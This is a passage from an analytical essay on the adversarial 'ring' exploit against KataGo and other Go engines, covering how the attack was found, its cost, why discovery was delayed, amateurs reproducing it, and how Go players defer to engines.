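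The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and Pelrine found that in five of those it had reached a won position and then let KataGo escape. Its search predicted KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, so it sometimes delayed a capture because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. The team tried those five positions again with a search that also simulated some of KataGo's own search. Simulating 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two of the positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 in all five. KataGo was therefore in serious trouble more often than it lost.

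Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help and may have made it slightly worse. Its strength came more from a plan it had learned than from looking further ahead.

The adversary's win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are low, but it had never trained against either engine, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Top professionals almost never beat these engines at such settings. FAR AI shows two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. Allowing for White's 6.5-point bonus, those margins mean the adversary ended up with all 361 points on the board.

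The adversary seldom beat either engine, although both misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does. An experienced player who had watched its games thought it had memorised KataGo's habits. While setting up a ring, it left many ways to spoil the plan, but they were moves KataGo tended not to choose. Another engine might play one of them without noticing any danger. This also fits a result from KataGo's own training history, in which adversaries did best against the version they had trained on, even when another version was weaker.

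The adversary played badly against people. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team then put it on the KGS Go Server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Its search modeled human opponents as if they played like KataGo. This must have hurt its play, but the team doubts that a better model of people would have helped much.

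The team's simple scripts could not replace the training. Once KataGo had the rule against early passing, even when it played without search, only the script that mirrored its moves won any games, and it won only occasionally. These results suggest that nobody would have found the ring exploit by playing nonsense, even though it is easy to describe.

### A run the team almost cancelled

Adam Gleave, who managed the project, later recalled that the team almost missed the exploit. After the team had blocked the premature pass, some members doubted that the method could beat the stronger KataGo, and they considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because some graphics processors in their cluster would otherwise have been idle. A few days later the adversary found a winning strategy, and its win rate rose abruptly.

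This is only Gleave's recollection, but it fits what the team published about the training. An adversary that rarely wins has little to learn from. The rule against passing had removed the easiest wins, even against weak victims, so one would expect a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Gleave did not say at which step of the curriculum the rise occurred.

The episode lowers the estimate of each attempt's chance of success in the simple model from the start, where the expected wait depends on that chance and the number of attempts. Even a team with the right method, the right target and plenty of computing power nearly gave up. A group that rented its machines by the hour would also have had to pay for those unpromising days. If Wang's team had stopped, it would have published only the passing exploit, which many players had already dismissed as a technicality.

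### The robot experiments as a warning

Gleave and colleagues had made the central idea public in May 2019. They treated simulated robots as an example of a wider problem. They named AlphaZero among the successes of self-play and warned that even apparently strong players trained this way can have serious failures that are hard to find.

The robot attacks also took little compute, with each adversary training for about eight hours on four processor cores. Random and motionless opponents won less than 1 percent of games against the victims in most of the environments, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat them. When the researchers retrained a victim against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but a newly trained adversary found another way to win. The same thing happened in Go when Wang's team blocked the premature pass and trained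 its adversary again.

A sceptic could still have doubted that the result would carry over to Go. The robots used no search, and nobody had called them superhuman. The attack also worked unevenly. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the adversary made one victim fall over in 88 percent of games, but it beat the other two only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly with four-legged robots, whose bodies gave it fewer joint positions to vary. The researchers took this as a sign that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A Go player controls much of the board, but only through legal moves, and the engine checks many possible replies before it moves.

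### When each ingredient became available

| Ingredient | Available from |
|---|---|
| A superhuman engine that outsiders could run | May 2018, with ELF OpenGo |
| A series of networks from beginner to expert level | 2018 at the latest, with Leela Zero |
| An efficient open training program for Go | February 2019, with KataGo |
| A published attack on a fixed victim trained by self-play | May 2019 |
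| The same idea combined with tree search | April 2020 |
| The first six of the eleven KataGo networks in the curriculum | Mid-2020 |

Those six networks came from a training run that Wu finished in 2020, and the other five from a later run on volunteers' computers. An attacker could have built a similar curriculum from Leela Zero's older networks instead.

By the second half of 2020, researchers could have assembled the whole method from publicly available parts. Timbers and colleagues had already built something very close to it at DeepMind, where another group had trained "exploiter" agents against the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019. A research project of this size can easily take a year, so the lack of methods explains the delay up to about 2021 fairly well, but it leaves a year or more unexplained.

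### What the run would have cost

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about 53,000 GPU-hours. In 2019 the large cloud companies charged roughly $2.50 to $3 an hour for a V100. By 2022 an attacker could rent an A100 for $1.10 an hour at a small provider or about $4 at a large one. An A100 generated the training games about 2.8 times as fast as a V100.

| Stage of training | V100 days | Cost in 2019 | Cost in 2022 |
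|---|---|---|---|
| 65% wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits | 750 | $45,000–54,000 | $7,000–25,000 |
| 94% wins at 4,096 visits | 1,206 | $72,000–87,000 | $11,000–41,000 |
| Finished adversary | 2,223 | $133,000–160,000 | $21,000–75,000 |

These figures cover one successful run and exclude salaries, failed experiments and the discounts that providers give for machines they can reclaim at any time. They may overstate the price of an attack in 2019, since KataGo's largest networks then had 20 blocks and needed about half as much computation per evaluation as the 40-block network the team attacked. The team itself used about 930 GPU-days on newer cards, which Nvidia launched in 2020 and 2021. Thirty of these cards could have finished the run in about a month.

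The training in the lowest row is also more than the discovery required. The adversary was already attacking rings before it reached the level in the top row, and the team trained its strongest version only after the exploit had become public. In 2019, a group that knew how to set up the run could have found out for perhaps $50,000 whether KataGo had a serious flaw.

That was too expensive for almost any hobbyist, but not for a company or a well-funded university group. Facebook had spent far more to train ELF OpenGo. Falling prices had made the attack about two to eight times cheaper by 2022, which helps explain why an academic team could keep machines running on a project that might not work, but not why the large laboratories didn't find the exploit earlier.

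### "Impossible" and "obvious"

When Gleave began the project, several people told him that he was wasting his time. He recalls that about half of those he spoke to thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw, while about half thought such flaws so obviously existed that demonstrating one was pointless. People on both sides were usually very confident.

These opinions contradict each other, yet they give the same advice. A researcher who is deciding whether to search can compare the cost with

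p · V

where p is the chance of finding a flaw and V is what the discovery would be worth. People who trust the engine put p close to zero. People who take the flaw for granted may put p close to one, but they set V close to zero, because they expect the result to tell nobody anything new. In both cases the product is too small to justify tens of thousands of dollars and months of work.

This split should have made the experiment more attractive, since either result would have proved half of the experts wrong. But people who are sure of an answer usually do not notice that their colleagues are just as sure of the opposite.

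Only the first opinion counts as deference, and there were better arguments for it than the engines' record of wins. Gleave thought that a flaw probably existed but was unsure how easy it would be to find. An attacker had to beat KataGo's search as well as its network, and with unlimited time that kind of search plays perfectly. Image classifiers had also become harder to fool as they trained on more data. He said the results led him to expect robustness to improve less with scale than he had thought.

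The second opinion concerns incentives more than deference. One researcher who discussed the results with Gleave had found a way to exploit AlphaZero in the small game Connect Four in 2018, and found it very unsurprising that the same was possible in Go. This case is useful because the researcher's belief predated the discovery and rested on an experiment. The researcher doubted that people would care about such a demonstration, and remarked that few had any incentive to look for flaws in Go engines. On this view, the ring flaw might never have been found if Gleave had not happened to do a doctorate on failures of this kind.

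Nobody surveyed researchers before the attack, and Gleave later wished he had, even informally. His account relies on his memory of the people he happened to meet, and he gave it after the project had succeeded. He may also remember people who warned him off better than people who had no strong view. His account is good evidence that researchers held both opinions, but "about half" is not a measurement. It also does not cover Go players, most of whom could not have trained an adversary whatever they believed.

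Another explanation for the delay is that people find the flaws that matter to them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the premature pass lasted for years because it did not affect games under human rules, and that players might otherwise have found and fixed it long ago. This explanation fits the ring exploit poorly, because that exploit works under human rules and remained unknown for just as long.

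The number of attempts may matter more. Before December 2022, only two groups, DeepMind's and Wang's, are known to have trained an adversary against a strong engine of this family, and both found a way to win. Two successes in two attempts suggest that the method was quite likely to find a weakness once a capable group committed to it, and that the delay came from a lack of groups willing to try. But researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, and Wang's attempt would have looked like a partial failure if the spare machines had been needed elsewhere.

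## Amateurs use the exploit, and the dispute over whether they could have found it

By mid-December 2022, less than three weeks after players first heard of the ring exploit, an amateur had used it to beat a KataGo bot. People had been running engines with the same flaw for four and a half years. The contrast led to a dispute over whether players could have found the exploit without a trained adversary.

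### From game records to a recipe

The players in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* started from the adversary's published games. One posted diagrams with a short instruction to surround KataGo's ring from inside and outside, and said KataGo would not defend it. Somebody asked whether it was really that easy. Someone later admitted that getting KataGo to build the ring was a separate problem.

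Another player suggested that the trick worked because KataGo treated the enemy groups inside its ring as dead, although it could not capture them at once and they took up its liberties. The player recommended letting KataGo build a group large enough to decide the game, denying it any small eyes, placing doomed stones inside its large eye spaces, and then filling its liberties from outside. In a quick trial, KataGo lost a large group, but the player still lost the game after paying too little attention to the rest of the board.

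The first player to report a win in the thread wrote "I did it!" and posted a game record. The opponent was a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts per move, roughly equivalent to 50 visits. The game used Japanese rules, so the win did not depend on the premature pass. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a 3 dan amateur called gennan described the winner as a 5 kyu player. The win came before news reached the thread that KataGo had begun to train on ring positions, a change Wu announced on 15 December.

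Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked is superhuman at 128 visits. If the bot ran that network, it may have played somewhat below that level, but it was still far stronger than any kyu player. The winner didn't report how many attempts it took.

The exploit spread further after newspapers reported Pelrine's wins in February 2023. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player noticed that people seemed to be using it on the Fox server, and another had seen someone beat the bots at AI Sensei, a game-review site. According to a comment by Wang's team under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a poster on Bilibili appeared to have given several versions of KataGo nine handicap stones and beaten them. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reported that by 17 April, Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, had demonstrated the method in a video.

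The reports from Fox and AI Sensei are only passing remarks. Firmer evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who had reported by mid-2023 that people outside their team had used the exploit against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine tested the exploit by hand more thoroughly than anyone else. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo ranked 9 dan, then the strongest bot on the KGS Go Server. Wang's team had no connection with the bot. Pelrine had studied the adversary's game records but used no computer help while playing, according to FAR AI's *Human games*.

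| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot started with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

Pelrine captured the ring in the one game he lost to JBXKata005, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With so few games, his true win rate against this bot could plausibly be from 68 to almost 100 percent. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, the range is wider, from about 30 to 93 percent. The wins at 100,000 visits show that a person can beat engines at that setting, but not how often.

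KataGo had already begun to train on ring positions when newspapers reported these results. The player gennan suspected that the copies on KGS had not yet received the update. At 100,000 visits, Pelrine beat a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament. FAR AI expected this network to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had attacked.

The nine-stone game was slightly harder to set up, because the bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. The game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits required more risk. At move 95, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to keep surrounding the ring. Leela Zero could later have saved the ring by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not respond to the threat and resigned after losing the ring.

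### How much skill the exploit takes

Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares this level to that of an international master in chess, who is unusually strong but well short of the world's best. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* quotes Pelrine as calling the strategy "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult".

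Vice reported that even intermediate players could exploit the blind spot, while *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warned that most readers would fail. The 5 kyu player's win shows that the exploit doesn't always require expert strength, at least against an engine that searches little. But understanding the trick isn't enough, since the forum player killed a large group and still lost. The attacker must also keep the inner group alive long enough, stop the ring from escaping and hold enough of the remaining board.

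Rank in ordinary games may be a poor guide to who can exploit an engine. The adversary ranked at only about 17 kyu against people, but after about a million practice games against KataGo, it beat KataGo at far higher settings than the 5 kyu player faced. Gailly, also a 5 kyu player, had likewise beaten HandTalk by studying that one program.

After KataGo was given extra training against the ring attack, a new adversary beat it with a later version. Practice helped Pelrine learn that version too, and FAR AI's website shows Pelrine using it to beat the retrained engine.

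### Copying the exploit and discovering it

Readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about how much credit Pelrine deserved. One objected that a training algorithm had used a large amount of computation to find the strategy, and that Pelrine had only carried it out. The author replied that chess and Go players routinely prepare with computers, friends and books, and that a player who uses a line from a book still wins the game.

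That reply is reasonable about winning, but it doesn't explain the delay. In December 2022, the forum players knew that an exploit existed and that it involved rings, and they could replay complete games in which it worked. A player in October 2022 would have needed to work all of this out. The three weeks it took to copy the exploit are therefore a poor estimate of how long it would have taken to discover.

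In July 2023, when Gleave and colleagues published an article about the exploit, a commenter argued that people could have found it without an algorithm. The commenter thought that a group of people who listed possible exploits would probably put "maybe it gets confused about liberties when a group is circular" among their first 1,000 ideas. Testing an idea might take one person a week of trial and error. A hundred good players could then test all 1,000 in

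1,000 ideas × 1 week ÷ 100 players = 10 weeks

The commenter thought morale was the main difficulty. After several weeks of failure, players might stop concentrating and overlook the one idea that worked. A possible remedy was to recruit 1,000 players and give each a single idea.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, put the chance of people finding the exploit unaided at "relatively low". Nobody had found it in the six years or so that open engines had been available, even though Go was one of the world's most popular board games, many players would have been interested in tactics against engines, and some might have stumbled on the flaw while making odd shapes for fun.

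Gwern's other argument came from computer security, where human reviewers tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones. If 1,000 reviewers each had an independent 1 percent chance of spotting a fault, the chance of all of them missing it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Yet old, heavily reviewed software still contains many faults, so reviewers' oversights can't be independent. Fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs, often finds faults that every reviewer missed. Gwern also compared the ring exploit to the tiny pixel changes that fool an image classifier, which people would probably never find by hand.

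### Somebody had already noticed the rings

The commenter's first assumption, that people would think of rings, is well supported. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dated the first discovery of the ring weakness to "like 2020 or 2021". The player dfan similarly commented under *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* that people already knew engines handled rings rather badly, but "it wasn't clear that there was a consistent method to exploit it."

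Both accounts are recollections from 2023, and neither names the person who first noticed the problem. But they agree with each other, and they show that at least a few people actually had the idea one to three years before the exploit appeared. There is no record that any of them spent a week trying to turn it into a way to win.

As a developer, Wu needed examples of the weakness for training. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he explained that vulnerable rings are so rare in professional games that it was hard to find enough of them, and that the adversary made them much easier to generate. A developer needs many varied examples to correct a misjudgment that an attacker can cause with a single reliable method.

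The remaining step might not have been very hard for someone who already knew that engines misjudged rings. An engine has to surround a group to kill it, so a player who wants the engine to build a ring can offer it a small group, which is how the exploit begins. This is easy to see in hindsight, though. According to dfan, the exploit requires very artificial play, and playing unexpectedly badly isn't enough. A tester's first attempts would probably have failed even though the idea was right, for example by losing too much elsewhere on the board, and the tester might have concluded that the idea was wrong.

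The commenter's plan allows only one week for each idea, so its success depends heavily on that week. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that rings are on the list, and a 30 percent chance that a player who tests them gets the exploit to work in a week. The second figure is a guess. The plan then succeeds with a probability of

0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

If three people test each idea independently, the probability rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.7³), or about 59 percent, but the work triples. Splitting the work among 1,000 players would help morale but wouldn't reduce the total.

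Even the original plan needs 1,000 weeks of work, about 19 years for one person, and would cost $1 million at an illustrative wage of $1,000 a week. Volunteers would have worked for free, but someone would have had to persuade them to spend a week each on ideas that nearly all fail. Renting the machines for the finished adversary in 2022 would have cost between $21,000 and $75,000, not counting the researchers' salaries. A search by hand may have been possible, but it was a poor choice for anyone who could have trained an adversary.

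Gwern's argument about overlapping searches applies only partly to Go. People and trained adversaries both found the premature pass, and both found that engines misjudge rings. Only the adversary is known to have found a repeatable way to create the rings and win. The comparison with altered pixels is weaker, because people can't see why a particular change of pixels fools a classifier, whereas forum players understood the ring exploit well enough to use it within weeks.

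### Incentives to search

The researcher who had exploited AlphaZero in Connect Four also joined the discussion and saw a lack of incentives as the main obstacle. If few people had a reason to look for flaws in Go engines, the lack of discoveries is weak evidence of how hard the flaws were to find. The researcher asked people who expected the ring flaw to be the last one whether they would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 against someone finding a new flaw in 50 researcher-years of searching. Even the commenter's plan would have taken well under half that effort.

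The rewards for Wang's team were uncertain too. A player in *Ars Technica article about go* noted in November 2022 that the first version of the attack paper was getting negative reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR, and in February 2023 that ICLR had rejected it. ICML, another major conference, accepted a revised version that year. An amateur without an academic career would have had even less to gain, apart from a higher rank on a server or the pleasure of beating the machine.

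### A worked estimate of accidental discovery

Gwern thought that players might have stumbled on the exploit. A simple formula gives the expected number of times this would have happened between May 2018 and November 2022:

E = G · r · a · c · f

Here G is the number of games people played against strong engines, r is the chance that the engine builds a large, vulnerable ring in a game, and a is the chance that the person then attacks and captures it. Given a capture, c is the chance that the person recognises the ring as the cause, and f is the chance that they then repeat the trick often enough to turn it into a method.

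Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the values below are illustrative, though some evidence supports the first two. The adversary that Wang's team put on KGS played more than 2,300 games in a month. At that rate, one bot would play nearly 130,000 games in 55 months. The three columns assume 1, 10 and 100 such bots. The highest value for r is Wu's upper estimate of 0.1 percent, which is generous because it includes rings built by either player.

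| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games against engines (G) | 130,000 | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Engine builds a vulnerable ring (r) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Person captures it (a) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Person recognises the cause (c) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Person turns it into a method (f) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected rings | 1.3 | 130 | 13,000 |
| Expected captures | 0.013 | 6.5 | 2,600 |
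| Expected recognitions of the cause | 0.00013 | 0.33 | 520 |
| Expected discoveries of the exploit (E) | about 0.000001 | 0.03 | 156 |

If discoveries occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−E). With the middle values, that chance is about 97 percent, so it would be unsurprising that nobody stumbled on the exploit. With the high values, someone would almost certainly have stumbled on it. The final results differ by a factor of about 100 million, so the formula can't settle the dispute.

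If the other values stay at their middle estimates, ten times as many games or rings would raise E to only 0.33. Raising a or c to 20 percent would give 0.13, and raising f to 30 percent would give 0.1. No single change makes an accidental discovery likely. If both G and r take their high values, E rises to about 3.3, and the chance of no discovery falls to about 4 percent.

The low values for a are plausible because a person playing a strong engine is usually far behind by the middle of the game and may resign before a ring is in danger. In Wang's sample game against KataGo and in Pelrine's, the decisive moments came around moves 190 to 210. Wu's estimate of r comes largely from ordinary play, and a weak player's odd moves might produce more rings than a professional's. One player in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had used a small version of KataGo since February 2020 without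 encountering a position like those discussed there. This fits a low rate, though it is only one user's experience.

The history of the flaw offers a partial check on the formula. The middle values give only about a 28 percent chance that even one person would recognise the cause, yet somebody noticed by 2020 or 2021 that engines misjudged rings. That person may have noticed it while analysing positions, which the formula leaves out. Otherwise, the middle values for G, r, a or c are probably too low. In either case, there is no public record of anyone developing the observation into a method, which is the step that f describes.

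A prize or a fashion for beating bots could easily have raised f by giving people who knew of the misjudgment a reason to experiment with it. But the formula assumes that all games are ordinary ones. A player who tries to make the engine build a ring can raise r from a tiny fraction of a percent to a large share of games, as Pelrine did, and so could learn more from a few dozen games than from millions of ordinary ones.

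### What the silence proves

The strength of Gwern's argument from silence therefore depends on how many people seriously searched. If each serious search independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the exploit, the chance that k searches all fail is 0.9ᵏ.

The table shows how k failed searches change the odds between this possibility and the claim that people could never have found the exploit unaided, assuming both are equally likely at the start.

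| Serious searches (k) | Chance that all fail, if each has a 10% chance | Updated probability that people could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Fifty failed searches would nearly settle the dispute in Gwern's favour, while two would hardly affect it. But if the searchers all tried similar things, as Gwern expects, the 50 would count as far fewer independent searches, and would be better evidence that people search in the same places than that no person could find the exploit.

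Nobody recorded how many serious searches took place. The engines' popularity is a poor substitute for that count, because most players use engines to practise or review games, not to make them fail. The known tests of ladders and openings were careful, but they weren't attempts to make an engine build a ring, so they count towards k only if a search for other weaknesses had a reasonable chance of turning up this one.

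A forum thread from August 2021, *a rare katago l&d issue*, shows how uncertain the count is. A 2 dan amateur in Britain was looking through KataGo's self-play games and found one where Black missed a chance to kill a large white group at move 173. The player remarked that it was "getting rarer to find AI bugs", and the thread received only four replies. This was a kind of search, and it found a mistake of the right general type, though there is no evidence that the group was a ring. But finding a mistake in a self-play game is very different from learning to cause it.

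Failed searches are also less likely to leave a record than successful ones. A player who spent a weekend trying strange shapes against KataGo and lost every game would have had little to post. The missing record is therefore consistent with many failed attempts, which would support Gwern, or with almost none, which would support the Connect Four researcher.

Someone could also have found the exploit without it becoming widely known, as largely happened with the early-passing trick on the Online Go Server. A player who used rings to gain rank on a server would have had good reason to keep quiet, since the bots' owners would have fixed the weakness once the method was published.

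## Engines as teachers: what is known about deference among Go players

From 2018 on, most people who ran a strong engine used it to study. Deference may have shaped this habit and so delayed the discovery of the ring exploit, but "deference" can mean three attitudes, and each needs separate evidence. A player may believe, correctly, that the engine is stronger than any person, may treat its evaluation of a position as the right answer, or may never try to refute it. These attitudes don't always go together. David Wu, for example, knew how strong KataGo was and still looked for its errors.

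### How players studied with engines

In February 2019, nine months after ELF OpenGo was released, Beomgeun Cho, who worked in public relations for the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go), said that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using the engine to analyse games. Facebook AI Research published his statement in its announcement of a new version of ELF OpenGo, and Cho gave no count of users.

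That version came with an archive of 87,000 games played since 1700. The archive rated players largely by how often they chose the move ELF OpenGo would have chosen. It also showed that the engine would have played a different move from Honinbo Shusaku's "ear-reddening" move, one of the most celebrated in the history of Go. The developers thus used agreement with the engine as a measure of quality, though they admitted in the same announcement that the engine had never mastered ladders.

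KataGo later became the favourite engine for study. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *Go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse attributed this to its estimate of the score in points. People judge games by counting points, so they could learn more from this number than from the chance of winning alone. Some broadcasts now show KataGo's estimates beside the board, and viewers who run the engine at home can check the commentary.

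By 2020 players were arguing about how engines affected them. The professional Lee Hajin wrote that "everyone is trying to imitate the ai style" and that professionals judged each other by it. The Go teacher antti (2020), in *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, disagreed. He expected players to get over the novelty, and had found that engines made some neglected openings look surprisingly playable. But he admitted that during training games he sometimes felt an urge to check the engine's move to spare himself the work.

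*How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), an essay by the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, describes an online school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used an engine during at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. Many confessed that they had got stuck on a hard move and glanced at an engine already running on a second monitor. Others wanted to look competent. They felt that they were still making their own decisions, but Vazquez Nuñez thinks that they, and many who only reviewed games with an engine, agreed with the engine without learning much. These are one teacher's estimates, and students who pay for lessons may rely on engines more than other players do.

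In Morse's experience, the same problem occurs mainly among players below dan level, who have become far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it.

Matovic (2026) started a forum thread, *Article*, about a magazine feature by the journalist Michelle Kim, and another member quoted parts of the feature. One professional said that AI seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension" and that studying it was more about developing an intuition than reasoning through each move. Lee Sedol complained, "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Seven months later, Lee sounded more positive on a panel reported by 장 (2026) in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, where he said Go had shown that people improve faster the more they understand and study AI.

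Engines also reduced deference to top human players. The feature describes how top male players stopped seeming infallible once anyone could use AI to see their mistakes. Players had always copied openings from masters. They now gave part of that authority to the engine, and nobody had a stronger engine to expose its mistakes.

### How closely professionals followed the engines

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from the corners of the board, where games usually begin. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, took nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a corner pattern as the first eight alternating moves there. They measured how concentrated play was with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

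H = Σ s(i)²

where s(i) is the share of pattern i in all the corner patterns played that year. If n patterns were equally common, H would be 1/n, so its inverse gives an equivalent number of equally common patterns.

| Measure | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index H | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Equivalent number of patterns (1/H) | about 200 | about 20 |
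| Share of 2021's ten most common patterns, strongest tenth of players | 4.0% (2003) | 66.8% (2021) |
| The same ten patterns, weakest tenth of players | 2.5% (2003) | 52.6% (2021) |

The strongest professionals converged most, so beginners were not the only ones following engines. Players also spent less time on these patterns during games and more on later moves, which suggests that they had prepared the openings at home. But the study has no comparison group, and a professional can also learn a pattern from an opponent who wins with it. Convergence doesn't prove blind trust either. If the new patterns are better, players who tested them thoroughly would have adopted them too.

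An earlier project by the same team, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), measured the quality of 749,190 moves, 30 from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Before engines became public, the average move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5 percent. Professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during a match, so they must have learned something beforehand. They also chose the engine's top move more often, and younger players improved most.

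In both studies, the turning point is the 2017 release of Leela, a program the researchers describe as far stronger than any professional. But Vazquez Nuñez puts Leela 0.11, the version players had at the end of that year, at the level of Europe's top players. AlphaGo had won its 60 online games around New Year 2017, so professionals may have copied its published games before they had a superhuman engine. This fits Facebook's archive, where agreement between professionals and ELF OpenGo jumped in 2016, two years before anyone outside the company could run that engine.

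In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million professional moves dating back to 1950, all from the first 60 moves of their games. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. This move also began to come earlier in the game.

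The new moves also got better. Before strong engines, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the team's quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. The rise of engines was associated with an extra gain of 0.515 points for novel moves, which left a gap of only

0.608 − 0.515 = 0.093 points

Memorised engine moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 40 percent of the moves in the collection matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues removed them, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 percent of opening sequences were new by move 21. It rose, too, in replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's choice. Professionals seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, at least early in the game.

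People disagree about how far this learning goes. Vazquez Nuñez argues that players have improved only before move 60, when they can imitate engines from memory. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a critique by a competitive player, also finds only a minimal effect in the data that Shin and colleagues used. Facebook's chart of agreement with ELF OpenGo covers moves 60 to 120, so if the 2016 jump appears there, it counts somewhat against Vazquez Nuñez's view. But agreement is a rough guide to quality, because ELF OpenGo's ability to predict professional moves stopped improving after less than a tenth of its training, while its strength kept growing.

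The same weakness affects the popular practice of counting how often a player's moves match an engine's. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives a rate of over 37 percent for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The website Live in the Future gives an average of 28.5 percent for professionals, which it attributes to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League. If the two figures are comparable, Shin Jin-seo chooses the engine's move about 9 more times per 100 moves than the average professional. But the 40 percent match in Shin and colleagues' collection covers seven decades, most of them before any strong engine existed. People often find the engine's move by themselves, so a match rate can measure copying only when compared with a baseline from similar positions.

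All these studies give only indirect evidence of whether players treat an engine's evaluation as the answer, because they measure moves in real games, not attempts to refute an engine. They also focus mostly on the opening, whereas the ring exploit is decided late in the game. A professional could copy every corner pattern from KataGo and still distrust its judgment of a capturing race.

### Checking an engine with the engine

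Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge the moves of recent players, whom it had probably influenced. If professionals had adopted one of KataGo's mistakes, the quality index would have counted it as an improvement. This probably matters little for openings, where KataGo's judgment is very good, but it would matter a great deal for any kind of position the engine consistently misjudges.

Players who checked their own suspicions had the same difficulty. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and thought the engine had missed a clever tactic about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game looked up the engine's calculations and found that KataGo had calculated the tactic and allowed it because it rated this the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. After a few experiences like this, a strong player would reasonably learn to doubt such suspicions.

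Vazquez Nuñez describes a similar effect in people who investigate cheating. They usually run a suspicious game through their own engine, see why the moves are good, and conclude from this that a person would naturally have played them.

Strong players do use KataGo to test ideas. Morse might predict that a different move will gain half a point, find that KataGo scores it three points lower, and try to work out why. This active study can be an excellent way to learn. But as with rings, it can't show him that his theory was right and KataGo was wrong unless KataGo changes its evaluation as he plays out the moves.

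### Deference during a game

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, explains that engines are hard to face because opponents are almost certain that an engine has an answer ready when it starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone. Strong players therefore avoid fighting.

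This is the most direct description of deference at the board, and it applies to the ring exploit. KataGo didn't defend an endangered ring because it evaluated the ring as safe. An opponent who took the lack of defense as a sign of deep calculation would have left the ring alone. In the estimate of accidental discoveries, such deference lowers the chance that a person who meets a vulnerable ring attacks it.

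Morse recalls Shin Jin-seo giving a similar account of the first game. KataGo played a very unusual third move, and Shin took it as a sign that the engine was using moves meant to exploit him. He defended too much, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. According to Morse, the organisers had not turned on the setting that produces such moves, and the move was an extremely unlikely result of KataGo's slight randomness.

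In the second game Shin Jin-seo chose the Flying Dagger opening, partly because it fills a large part of the board and leaves the engine less room to catch up. He had memorised KataGo's own answers to the opening's complications. He survived a hard fight and won by four and a half points, then won the third game by eleven and a half. Morse thought Shin had calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo had judged the resulting positions better. If so, an opponent who assumes the engine has calculated everything overestimates it.

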